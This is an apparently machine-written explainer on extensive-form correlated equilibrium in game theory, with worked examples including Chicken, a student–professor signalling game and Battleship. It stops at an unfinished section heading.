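# Extensive-form correlated equilibrium: private recommendations at each decision point and how such equilibria are computed

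## What do game trees and correlated equilibrium mean?

An extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) is a form of coordinated play for games in which players move in turn, often without seeing everything that has happened so far. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges defined it in 2008, building on the mathematician Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium. In Aumann's version, a trusted mediator randomly draws a plan for all players and privately recommends to each of them what to do. In an EFCE, the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the decision it applies to. Most research on EFCE concerns what players can gain from such a mediator and how fast a computer can find an equilibrium.

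### The game tree

A game tree, also known as a game in extensive form, is a branching diagram of everything that can happen in a game. Play starts at the root, each branch is a move, and every player receives a payoff when play reaches an end point, or leaf. At some points, chance picks the branch instead of a player, as in a coin toss or the deal of a card, with fixed probabilities that everyone knows.

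*Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) gives a small example. Player 1 opens with L or R. After R, player 1 picks S or T. A fair coin toss follows S. Player 2 then makes a single move, and the game ends. The table lists the payoffs, with player 1's first.

| Player 1's moves | Coin | Player 2's options and the payoffs |
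|---|---|---|
| L | no toss | a: (11, 3), b: (3, 0) |
| R, then S | heads | a: (0, 0), b: (0, 10) |
| R, then S | tails | c: (0, 4), d: (24, 0) |
| R, then T | no toss | c: (6, 0), d: (0, 1) |

When player 2 chooses between a and b, player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 played L, or played R and S with the coin landing heads. These two points of the tree form an information set, which is a set of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The two points where player 2 chooses between c and d form another. All points in an information set must offer the same moves, because otherwise the player could tell them apart by the moves available. Card games have many such sets. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a deck of jack, queen and king that Farina (2023) uses as a running example in *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games*, a player who holds the queen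 faces one information set that covers both cards the opponent might have.

A player has perfect recall if they never forget their own earlier moves or observations. In the tree, this means that all points in an information set must come after the same sequence of that player's own moves. Both players in the example have perfect recall. Player 1 would not if they had to move again after both L and R and those two decision points were in the same information set, because player 1 would then have forgotten the opening move.

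### Strategies, and how many there are

A pure strategy fixes one move at every information set of a player. Player 1 has two information sets with two moves each, so there are four pure strategies: LS, LT, RS and RT. LS and LT lead to the same play, because a player who opens with L never chooses between S and T. A reduced strategy fixes a move only at the information sets that the player's own earlier moves leave reachable. Player 1's reduced strategies are L, RS and RT. Player 2's reduced strategies are the same as the four pure ones (ac, ad, bc and bd), because no move by player 2 makes either of player 2's information sets unreachable.

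We can turn the tree into a payoff table by listing one player's reduced strategies as rows and the other's as columns, then averaging the payoffs in each cell over the coin's outcomes. Game theorists call this table the normal form or strategic form.

| | ac | ad | bc | bd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 11, 3 | 11, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| RS | 0, 2 | 12, 0 | 0, 7 | 12, 5 |
| RT | 6, 0 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 | 0, 1 |

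Twelve cells is not many, but in larger trees the number of strategies can grow exponentially when a player has parallel information sets and strategies that can't be merged, as player 2 does here. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* gives a simple example. One player chooses among k branches, and the other sees the choice and answers left or right. The second player has k information sets, and a strategy needs an answer for each of them, so there are 2^k strategies. The tree has only 3k + 1 points. With k = 30, that is 91 points and 1,073,741,824 strategies.

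This is an extreme case, but ordinary games also have many strategies. The trees in von Stengel and colleagues' experiments had on the order of 2^√N reduced strategies for N points, or roughly a million at 400 points. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two moves each, which gives 64 pure strategies. Reduction leaves the first player with 27 strategies and the second with all 64.

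Players can also randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy puts a probability on each pure strategy, so the player draws a complete plan before the game and then follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player makes a separate random choice at each information set when play reaches it. For k parallel left-or-right decisions, specifying a mixed strategy takes 2^k − 1 numbers, while a behaviour strategy takes k.

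A player with perfect recall loses nothing by this saving. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy of such a player has a behaviour strategy that leads to each point of the tree with the same probability, whatever strategies the others use. Suppose player 2 tosses one coin before the game and plays ac on heads and bd on tails. Tossing a fresh coin at whichever information set comes up gives the same result, since play reaches only one of the two sets. The theorem requires the other players to choose independently of player 2's coin. A mediator who advises several players from one random draw violates that condition, which is a large part of why correlated play in trees is harder to describe than independent play.

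### Sequences and realisation plans

Behaviour strategies are short but awkward to compute with. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of all the moves leading to it, so expected payoffs are not linear in a player's own choices. Taking these products as the variables solves this problem.

A sequence is the list of one player's own moves on the way to a point in the tree. Player 1 has five: the empty sequence ∅, L, R, RS and RT. Player 2 also has five: ∅, a, b, c and d. A realisation plan x gives each sequence σ of player 1 the probability x(σ) that player 1 makes all the moves in it (provided the other player and chance let the game get that far). Besides being non-negative, these numbers have to satisfy only a few equations:

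x(∅) = 1

x(L) + x(R) = x(∅)

x(RS) + x(RT) = x(R)

The empty sequence has probability 1, and at each information set the probabilities of the continuations sum to the probability of the sequence leading there. For player 2's plan y, the equations are y(∅) = 1, y(a) + y(b) = y(∅) and y(c) + y(d) = y(∅). Dividing the probability of each continuation by the probability of the sequence leading to it gives the behaviour strategy. If x(R) = 0.6 and x(RS) = 0.45, player 1 plays S with probability 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75 when that choice arises. This step requires perfect recall, which ensures that a single sequence leads to each information set.

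Player 1's expected payoff is now

11·x(L)·y(a) + 3·x(L)·y(b) + 12·x(RS)·y(d) + 6·x(RT)·y(c),

where the 12 is the payoff of 24 times the probability ½ of tails. For a fixed y this is linear in x, which is what makes fast algorithms possible.

Farina states Kuhn's theorem in these terms: the realisation plans that satisfy the equations are exactly the weighted averages of those whose entries are all 0 or 1, which are the reduced strategies. The equations therefore cover every mixture of reduced strategies. There are also few of them, since a player never has more sequences than the tree has points. In the example with k = 30, the player has a billion strategies but only 61 sequences. Von Stengel's *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996) introduced this description under the name "sequence form". I. V. Romanovskii had derived an equivalent one in 1962, but English-speaking researchers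 overlooked it for decades.

### From Nash equilibrium to correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy, possibly mixed, and no player can gain by changing only their own. The players randomise independently. In the small tree, L against ac is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 11 and would get 0 from RS or 6 from RT. Player 2 gets 3, the most they can get against L. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

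In 1974 Aumann defined correlated equilibrium, which relaxes the requirement that players randomize independently. He illustrated it in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can yield or dare.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each player independently yields with probability 2/3, and each has an expected payoff of 4⅔. This payoff is lower partly because both players dare one time in nine, and then both get 0.

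A mediator now draws one of the three other cells, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own part. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. For a player who hears "yield", the other is equally likely to have heard either word, so obeying is worth ½·6 + ½·2 = 4 and daring is worth ½·7 + ½·0 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of 5. No Nash equilibrium of Chicken, and no public lottery over its Nash equilibria, gives both players that much. The recommendations must be private because a player who could see that the draw was yield–yield would dare.

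In general, the mediator draws from a publicly known distribution μ over the cells of the table. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for each player and each recommendation, no other action has a higher expected payoff, given what the recommendation reveals about the others and assuming that they obey. For player 1 and the recommendation to yield in Chicken, the condition is

(6 − 7)·μ(yield, yield) + (2 − 0)·μ(yield, dare) ≥ 0.

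Each bracket is the payoff from obeying minus the payoff from daring. Strictly, the weights should be the conditional probabilities after hearing "yield", but these differ from the μ's only by a common positive factor, which doesn't affect the inequality. The condition simplifies to μ(yield, yield) ≤ 2·μ(yield, dare), and the mediator's draw satisfies it because 1/3 ≤ 2/3. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, so Nash's theorem guarantees that a correlated equilibrium exists. The 1974 definition let players observe more than their own recommended action, but Aumann notes that the two versions are equivalent in practice.

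### Finding an equilibrium, and finding the best one

The incentive conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities, and so are the requirements that the probabilities be non-negative and sum to 1. A correlated equilibrium can therefore be found with a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. A two-player table with m rows and n columns gives mn variables and m(m − 1) + n(n − 1) incentive inequalities, so Chicken has four of each. Von Stengel points out in *Correlated Equilibria* that the same construction works for any number of players.

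A linear program can also find an equilibrium that maximises a linear objective, such as the sum of expected payoffs. In Chicken, the largest sum comes from drawing yield–yield with probability 1/2 and each of the two outcomes in which only one player yields with probability 1/4. Each player then expects 5.25, slightly more than the 5 in Aumann's example.

Nash equilibria are harder to find. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) stress in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that Nash's existence proof, which relies on a fixed-point theorem, is not constructive. NP-hardness, the usual label for a hard problem, fits badly here because the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for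 every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. For problems that always have a solution, complexity theorists use other classes, including PPAD, which Goldberg (2011) describes in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* as problems whose solutions must exist because of one specific combinatorial principle. Finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

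In *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008), Papadimitriou and Roughgarden argue that game theorists should care about running times because an equilibrium nobody can compute is implausible as a model of behaviour. They quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." They concede that several game theorists do not see the point.

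They also warn that correlated equilibria of payoff tables can be easy to compute "for the wrong reason", because the input is already enormous. The same problem arises with game trees, where an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the table can still be exponential in the size of the tree. For the tree with 91 points, the table has 30 rows and 2^30 columns, so Aumann's linear program would have about 32 billion variables and around 10^18 inequalities.

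With compact descriptions, finding an optimal correlated equilibrium can also be much harder than finding just any equilibrium. This is unusual for objects defined by linear inequalities, where usually both tasks are tractable or neither is. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with every other player and uses the same action in all of them. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden find one correlated equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time, but finding the one with the largest payoff sum is NP-hard. Their method needs each player to have a manageable number of strategies. For games where the number of strategies is exponential in the size of the description, such as game trees, they expected that "radically different methods" would be necessary.

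## How does a private recommendation at every decision point work?

Von Stengel and Forges kept Aumann's random draw but changed when players learn the result. Their 2008 paper, *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, defines the EFCE for any game tree with perfect recall, with or without chance moves.

### Sealed envelopes

The recommendations are easiest to picture as slips of paper in sealed envelopes.

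1. The mediator announces a distribution μ over profiles of reduced strategies. A profile contains one reduced strategy for each player.
2. The mediator secretly draws one profile from μ.
3. The mediator writes each move in the profile on a slip, and seals the slip in an envelope marked with the move's information set.
4. The game begins. A player who reaches an information set opens its envelope, reads the slip, and then plays whatever they like.

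The envelopes turn the original game into a larger one, in which a strategy is a rule for responding to the slips. The distribution μ is an EFCE if obeying every slip is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that no player can raise their expected payoff by disobeying while the others obey.

For a small example, take Chicken and add an earlier move for player 1, who chooses either In or Out. Out ends the game with 4.5 for each player. After In, player 1 yields or dares, and then player 2 yields or dares without having seen which player 1 chose. As before, each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both dare. Otherwise the one who dares gets 7 and the other gets 2.

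The mediator always recommends In, and picks yield–yield, yield–dare or dare–yield with probability 1/3 each. Player 1 opens the first envelope and reads "In". The second envelope is still sealed, so player 1 expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 from obeying, which is better than the 4.5 from leaving. Player 1 goes In and opens the second envelope. If the recommendation is to yield, player 1's expected payoff drops to 4. Player 1 would now rather have left but no longer can, and daring has an expected payoff of only 3.5, so player 1 yields.

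Under Aumann's definition, player 1 would learn the whole strategy before the first move. If it were "In, then yield", player 1 would leave, because leaving gives 4.5 and following the strategy gives 4. The same draw therefore works only if the recommendations stay in sealed envelopes until player 1 reaches each decision point.

### What a recommendation gives away

A player can use each recommendation to infer what else the mediator drew. In this example, player 1 learns nothing from "In", because the mediator always recommends it, but learns as much about player 2 from "yield" or "dare" as in ordinary Chicken.

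A slip can also be evidence about moves that other players have already made. Recall the tree with the coin toss, in which player 2 chooses between a and b without knowing whether player 1 played L, or played R and S with the coin landing heads. Player 2 wants to play a in the first case, for 3 instead of 0, and b in the second, for 10 instead of 0. Write μ(L, a) for the probability that the mediator draws L for player 1 and a for player 2, and μ(RS, a) likewise. Obeying "a" is optimal if

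3·μ(L, a) ≥ ½·10·μ(RS, a),

where ½ is the probability of heads. The mediator therefore has to pair a with L at least 5/3 times as often as with RS. If the two pairings were equally common, player 2 would read "a" and play b.

In a longer game, a player's beliefs change with every recommendation and observation. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, see this as the main challenge of the concept, since the mediator must account for all these changes when choosing μ.

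### What happens after a player disobeys

A player who disobeys receives no further recommendations, while the other players go on receiving and obeying theirs. This follows from the use of reduced strategies, so it doesn't require a mediator who watches for disobedience. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bet at once, or check and then call or fold if the opponent bets. Suppose the drawn plan for a queen is to bet. The plan then has no move for responding to a bet after checking the queen, so a player who checks anyway receives no recommendation if the opponent bets.

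Perfect recall ensures that this works in every game tree. After deviating from a recommendation, a player can reach only those of their own information sets that follow the deviation, and the drawn plan never leads to those sets. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator instead draws a move for every information set, including those the plan rules out, and a separate rule stops recommendations to anyone who disobeys, but the incentives are the same.

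Leaving these slips out doesn't shrink the set of outcomes that a mediator can achieve. Advice for after one's own disobedience is useful only to someone who disobeys, so removing it can't make obedience less attractive. (Some variants do keep advising deviators, such as the one in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria* (2022).)

Writing only moves on the slips does not rule out any equilibrium outcomes. A device could instead send arbitrary messages, such as colours, and each player could have a rule for turning the colours they have seen into moves. If those rules form an equilibrium, a mediator who knows them can apply them for the players and send the resulting moves. Each player then knows no more than they did when they saw the colours, so any deviation available to them now was also available then, and it would not have benefited them.

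It matters that the other players keep obeying, because their envelopes also cover situations that arise only when somebody disobeys. In the coin-toss tree, suppose the mediator always recommends L and a. Player 2 then never gets to choose between c and d, but the envelope for that choice must still contain c. If it contained d, player 1 could ignore the advice, play R and S, and expect 12 instead of 11. The definition does not require that player 2 would want to play c there, because obedient play never reaches that choice. An EFCE, like a Nash equilibrium, can therefore rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

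### The condition as linear inequalities

A player in the larger game can disobey in many places, but checking one kind of disobedience is enough. In a trigger deviation, a player obeys until a particular recommendation a arrives at a particular information set I, then ignores the mediator and follows their own plan p.

Checking trigger deviations is enough because the possible plays under any disobedient strategy can be sorted by the slip at which the player first disobeys. These cases don't overlap, so the strategy's total gain is the sum of the gains from separate trigger deviations. If none of those gains is positive, neither is the sum. The plan p needs to depend only on I and a, because the player obeyed the earlier slips, and those contained only the moves that led to I.

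In a slightly simplified notation, the condition that Yorulmaz and Başar give for each player, each I, each a and each p is

Σ π(z)·μ(z)·u(z) over all z in Z(I, a) ≥ Σ π(z)·μ(I, a, z)·u(z) over all z in Z(I, p).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is a leaf of the tree, and u(z) is the player's payoff there.
- π(z) is the product of the probabilities of the chance moves on the path to z, or 1 if there are none.
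- Z(I, a) is the set of leaves that play can reach after the player makes move a at I.
- Z(I, p) is the set of leaves that play can reach through I if the player follows p from there on.
- μ(z) is the probability that the drawn profile contains all players' moves on the path to z.
- μ(I, a, z) is the probability that the drawn profile contains the player's own moves leading to I, the move a at I, and all the other players' moves on the path to z.

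The left side is the player's payoff from obeying, and the right side is the payoff from deviating. Both sides include only plays in which the trigger arrives, each weighted by its probability. The inequality is linear because π and u are fixed numbers and each μ term is a sum of entries of the distribution.

In the extended Chicken game, one trigger deviation is for player 1 to play Out (the plan) when the mediator recommends In (the trigger). The left side of the inequality covers the four outcomes of Chicken and equals ⅓·6 + ⅓·2 + ⅓·7 + 0·0 = 5. The right side has a single leaf, and player 2 doesn't move before it, so μ(I, a, z) is the probability that the mediator recommends In, which is 1. The right side is therefore 4.5, and the inequality holds. The table lists all the trigger deviations that matter in this game.

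| Player | Trigger | Obeying | Own plan | Deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | 5 | Out | 4½ |
| 1 | In | 5 | In, then yield | 4⅔ |
| 1 | In | 5 | In, then dare | 4⅔ |
| 1 or 2 | yield | 2⅔ | dare | 2⅓ |
| 1 or 2 | dare | 2⅓ | yield | 2 |

Obeying gives a higher payoff than deviating in every case, so the mediator's distribution is an EFCE, and each player's expected payoff is 5. In the second and third rows, player 1 goes In either way, but ignoring the second envelope lowers the expected payoff by ⅓, which is the value of the lost advice. The payoffs in the last two rows are multiplied by the probability of the trigger. "Yield" is recommended with probability ⅔ and is then worth 4, which gives 2⅔.

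Checking deterministic plans after the trigger is enough, because randomising over plans only averages their gains. The largest gain from any trigger deviation measures how far a distribution is from equilibrium. If that gain is at most ε, the distribution is an ε-EFCE.

These inequalities define the concept but are hard to use for computing it, because both the number of plans p and the number of entries in μ can be exponential in the size of the tree. The number of plans is the easier problem to handle. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) replaces the player's search for the best trigger deviation with its linear-programming dual, which leads back to the compact program of the 2008 paper.

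### What the mediator does not do

The mediator chooses every recommendation before the first move and does not change any in response to play. Players cannot report anything to the mediator, so they cannot influence the recommendations by lying about what they have seen.

The draw is also independent of chance moves. In the coin-toss tree, player 1 gets 24 if R and S are played, the coin lands tails, and player 2 then plays d. A mediator who could foresee the coin toss might recommend S only when the coin would land tails. In an EFCE the mediator cannot foresee the toss, so a recommendation to play S carries no information about the coin.

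The advice can still fit what a player has seen, because that determines which envelope they open. In Kuhn poker, the mediator prepares separate envelopes for the jack, the queen and the king without knowing who will hold which card, and each player opens only envelopes for the card they are dealt.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Every Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies is an EFCE. Suppose the mediator draws each move independently, with its Nash equilibrium probability. Players then learn nothing about each other from their slips. If a player could gain by switching to a plan p on reading "a" at I, they could gain as much in the original game by making the same switch whenever their own randomisation picked a at I, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium.

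Every finite game tree with perfect recall has an EFCE, because Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies and Kuhn's theorem lets us convert it into one in behaviour strategies. Another proof uses linear-programming duality instead of Nash's theorem and leads to an efficient algorithm.

### Where the definition came from

Forges and von Stengel (2002) introduced the EFCE in *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees* because Aumann's correlated equilibrium leads to NP-hard problems in game trees, even with two players and no chance moves. They proposed signals that players receive "locally", at their information sets, and reported that this made the two-player problem without chance moves solvable in polynomial time. They wrote a second research report, *Extensive form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2006), before the journal article of 2008.

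Forges had already used the name in the 1980s for a different concept from the 2008 one. In *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games With Incomplete Information* (Forges, 1988), "extensive form correlated equilibrium" payoffs are those that players can reach with an "autonomous device", which sends each player messages during the game and receives no input. These messages arrive stage by stage, whereas each envelope in the 2008 concept belongs to one information set. Both meanings remain in use. The economics paper *Information design in multi-stage games* credits the term to Forges's 1986 article, *An approach to communication equilibria*, while Farina and colleagues use it for the 2008 concept.

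### Can players do without the mediator?

Whoever prepares the envelopes knows every player's plan, and could leak it or rig the draw. If the players have nobody they trust with that job, an EFCE may describe an outcome they can't reach.

Urbano and Vila (2002), in *Computational Complexity and Communication*, tried to replace the mediator with cryptography. They argued that two players with limited computing power can reach any correlated equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs just by talking, because profitable deviations would be too complicated to compute. But Teague (2008), in *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games*, showed that their approach was flawed.

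An earlier construction, from Dodis, Halevi and Rabin's *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), has held up better. It lets two players draw a pair of moves so that each learns only their own. For ordinary Chicken, it works roughly as follows. Alice shuffles the list of three pairs, encrypts every move and sends Bob the result. Bob picks a pair at random and disguises the encryption of Alice's move, so that Alice can't tell which pair it came from. Alice decrypts it and learns what to play. She then reveals Bob's moves for the whole shuffled list, and Bob looks up the one he picked. If his move is "yield", it could have come from either of two pairs, so he doesn't know what Alice will do. Along the way, both players prove, without revealing their secrets, that they have followed the rules.

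This solution needs players who can talk before the game, cannot break the encryption, and won't deviate for a negligible gain. It also needs a punishment, so if Alice catches Bob cheating, she plays whatever limits his payoff the most. In Chicken she dares, which leaves Bob with at most 2, while obeying is worth at least 4 to him whichever move he is told to play.

In other games, the punishment may hurt the punisher so much that the threat isn't credible. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that some two-player games have correlated equilibria that no protocol can implement without such empty threats. A protocol can avoid empty threats only if every recommendation is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium.

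With more players, the cryptography may be unnecessary. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Āzacis, 2024) showed that four players can implement essentially every correlated equilibrium of a finite game with complete information through ordinary conversation before the game. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026) replaces the mediator of a two-player game with a blockchain program that holds both players' deposits and publishes the recommendations. This is much simpler than secure computation, but it gives up the privacy that an EFCE depends on.

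These protocols give each player their advice before the underlying game begins. That answers the objection for Aumann's concept but only partly for EFCE, which also requires each recommendation to stay hidden until it is needed. If player 1 in the extended Chicken game learned both recommendations in advance, the equilibrium would no longer hold, even if the draw were secure. A protocol for game trees would have to reveal each recommended move only at its information set, without telling the other players which information set that is.

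## What can players gain when later recommendations stay hidden?

In Chicken with an exit, sealing player 1's second envelope kept one particular draw stable. The effect is much bigger in a signalling game from *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*. If the student in that game learns the whole plan in advance, no mediator can prevent the outcome with the lowest sum of payoffs. Hiding each recommendation until it applies lets a mediator reach the highest sum the game allows.

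### A student, a professor and a free signal

A student is good or bad, with probability ½ each. The student learns which and sends a professor one of two signals, X or Y. The signal itself does not affect the student's payoff. The professor sees the signal but not the student's type, and accepts or refuses the student. The table lists the payoffs, with the student's first.

| | Accept | Refuse |
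|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Both types of student want a place, but the professor wants to accept only the good type. If the signal carries no information, accepting is worth ½·10 + ½·0 = 5 to the professor and refusing is worth 6, so the professor refuses and the payoffs are (0, 6).

A good student wants to prove their quality, but a bad student can send any signal that a good one can. Suppose the mediator recommends X to the good student and Y to the bad one, and tells the professor to accept only students who send X. The bad student ignores the advice and also sends X. The professor foresees this and goes back to refusing everyone.

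### Why knowing the whole plan spoils it

Randomising doesn't help if the student sees the whole plan at the start, as in a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), which is Aumann's concept applied to a game tree. The student's plan contains a signal to send if the student is good and a signal to send if the student is bad, and it may also reveal something about what the professor will do.

Suppose the plan is "X if good, Y if bad". If, given this plan, the professor is more likely to accept X than Y, a bad student would send X instead. If the professor is more likely to accept Y, a good student would send Y instead. The student therefore follows the plan only if the professor is equally likely to accept X and Y. If the plan has the same signal for both types, good and bad students have the same chance of acceptance anyway.

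So in every NFCE, the professor accepts good and bad students with the same overall probability, q. The professor's expected payoff is

½·[10q + 6(1 − q)] + ½·[0·q + 6(1 − q)] = 6 − q.

The professor can get 6 by ignoring the mediator and refusing everyone. An equilibrium must give the professor at least that much, so q = 0. Every NFCE therefore ends in refusal with payoffs (0, 6), and so does every Nash equilibrium, since Nash equilibria are a special case of NFCEs.

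### A password that only the good student receives

In an EFCE, the student has two envelopes, one for each type, and opens only the one for their actual type. The mediator can therefore tell the good student something that the bad student never learns.

The mediator tosses a coin to decide which signal the professor will accept. The good student's slip names that signal. A second, independent toss decides whether the bad student's slip names X or Y, so there are four equally likely draws.

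| Good student's slip | Bad student's slip | Professor's slips |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | accept X, refuse Y |
| X | Y | accept X, refuse Y |
| Y | X | refuse X, accept Y |
| Y | Y | refuse X, accept Y |

Nobody gains by disobeying:

- The good student gets 4 by sending the recommended signal and 0 by sending the other one.
- The bad student learns nothing about which signal the professor will accept. Either signal works with probability ½, so obeying and disobeying are both worth 3.
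- A professor whose slip says "accept" has received the signal that every good student sends and half of the bad students send. The student is therefore good with probability ½ / (½ + ¼) = 2/3. Accepting is worth 10·2/3 = 20/3, and refusing is worth 6.
- A professor whose slip says "refuse" knows that the student is bad, because a good student would have sent the other signal. Refusing is worth 6 and accepting is worth 0.

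The student's expected payoff is ½·4 + ½·3 = 3.5. The professor's is ½·10 + ½·(½·0 + ½·6) = 6.5. Both do better than in any NFCE. Their combined expected payoff rises from 6 to 10, the most any play could achieve, because the payoffs sum to 14 when the professor accepts a good student and 6 otherwise. Cheval, Horn and colleagues retell the example as a job-signalling game with the same payoffs in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025).

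The accepted signal works as a password. With two possible passwords, a bad student guesses right half the time. With M signals, the guess succeeds with probability 1/M, and the expected payoffs are

2 + 3/M for the student and 8 − 3/M for the professor.

With ten signals, that is 2.3 and 7.7. As M grows, the payoffs approach (2, 8), which is what the players would get if the professor could see the student's type. More signals therefore benefit the professor at the student's expense, and the sum stays at 10. (With M = 1 there is nothing to guess, and the professor refuses everyone.)

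The mediator could also favour the student by giving the bad type a hint. Suppose there are two signals and the bad student's slip contains the password with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. A professor who reads "accept" then believes that the student is good with probability 3/5, so accepting is worth 6, the same as refusing. The payoffs become (4, 6). If the probability were above 2/3, the professor would refuse.

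This kind of password is impossible if the student learns the full plan at the start, because a bad student would then see the signal recommended to a good student. Drawing all the moves together lets the mediator match the professor's response to the student's signal, and hiding the good student's recommendation stops the bad student from copying it. In this game, chance decides who receives the password. Von Stengel and Forges also consider a version where the student chooses whether to be good and can learn the password only after following the recommendation to be good.

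### Battleship with deliberate misses

The signalling game can be solved by hand. To find out what an optimal mediator does in longer games, *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* introduced two benchmark games and computed EFCEs that maximise social welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. One is a version of Battleship. Each player secretly places ships on their own grid, then the players take turns firing at cells of the other's grid. Both learn whether each shot hit. The game ends when one player has lost every ship or both have used all their shots. A player gains the value of each enemy ship sunk and loses γ times the value of each of their own ships sunk, where γ is at least 1. When γ is above 1, each sinking lowers the owner's payoff by more than it raises the opponent's.

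In the smallest example, each player has three cells, two shots, and one single-cell ship worth 1. With γ = 2, sinking a ship gives the attacker 1 and the ship's owner −2, so it lowers welfare by 1. In the best Nash equilibrium, both players place their ships and fire at random. The table compares this equilibrium with the best EFCE.

| | Best Nash equilibrium | Best EFCE |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sinks player 2's ship | 5/9 | 4/9 |
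| Player 2 sinks player 1's ship | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| Both ships survive | 1/9 | 5/18 |
| Social welfare | −8/9 | −13/18 |

The mediator makes a peaceful ending two and a half times as likely, mostly by telling players to miss on purpose. It assigns each ship to a random cell, and then recommends shots as follows:

1. Player 1 fires at the cell that holds player 2's ship with probability only 2/27, and otherwise at an empty one.
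2. Player 2 always fires at an empty cell.
3. Player 1 fires at player 2's ship with probability 2/5.
4. Player 2 fires at one of the two remaining cells, and hits with probability ½.

The threat of punishment can make a player obey a recommendation to fire at a cell that is probably empty, even when another shot has a better chance of winning. Each envelope applies to one particular history of shots, so the mediator can prepare a punishment for every shot it didn't recommend. If player 1 fires at a cell that wasn't recommended and misses, player 2's next envelope can name the cell assigned to player 1's ship.

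The 2/5 in step 3 comes from this threat. If player 1 obeys, they sink player 2's ship with probability 2/5, and otherwise player 2 has an even chance of sinking player 1's. Obeying is therefore worth 2/5·1 + 3/5·½·(−2) = −1/5. If player 1 fires at the other remaining cell, they hit with probability 3/5, but after a miss player 2 learns where player 1's ship is and sinks it. Disobeying is therefore also worth 3/5·1 + 2/5·(−2) = −1/5. If the recommended shot hit any less often, player 1 would disobey.

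Player 2 is also indifferent between obeying the recommendation to miss deliberately in step 2 and firing at another cell. Player 2 knows that the recommended cell is empty, so each of the other two cells holds player 1's ship with probability ½. Firing at one of them is worth ½·1 + ½·(−2) = −½, because player 1 will sink player 2's ship after a miss. Obeying leads to a win with probability 3/10 and a loss with probability 2/5, so it is worth 3/10·1 + 2/5·(−2) = −½.

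After player 1's first shot, player 2 can punish player 1 for disobeying without knowing it, because player 2's slip only names a cell to shoot at. That cell is empty if player 1 has obeyed and may hold player 1's ship if not, but player 2 doesn't know which is the case.

But this punishment can't be certain. If a wrong first shot always led player 2 to fire at the assigned cell, player 1 would do better to place the ship elsewhere and ignore all the advice.

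All the extra welfare goes to player 2, whose expected payoff rises from −7/9 to −11/18. Player 1 gets −1/9 in both equilibria. No EFCE can give player 1 less, because they can secure that much without a mediator by placing the ship and firing at random.

The mediator achieves more when the penalty for losing a ship is larger. As γ grows, the probability that both ships survive approaches 1/3 in the best EFCE but stays at 1/9 in the best Nash equilibrium. Player 1's advantage from firing first also disappears.

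Ling and Fang (2022), in *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, studied a mediator that optimises its recommendations only after the players have placed their ships and fired their first shots independently at random. With three cells and two shots each, this didn't raise welfare. Player 1 accepts a worse second shot only in return for a deliberate miss by player 2, who has already fired the shot that could have been that miss. In longer games, the players have more concessions left to trade. With six cells and three shots each, the probability of a sinking after the first exchange fell from 0.44 to 0.28 for γ = 2, and to 0.22 for γ = 5.

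These experiments compare an EFCE with Nash play, so they don't separate the benefit of hiding recommendations from the benefit of correlation in general. In the student and professor game, the best NFCE is no better than a Nash equilibrium, so any gain from an EFCE comes from hiding later recommendations.

### A smuggler with a passcode

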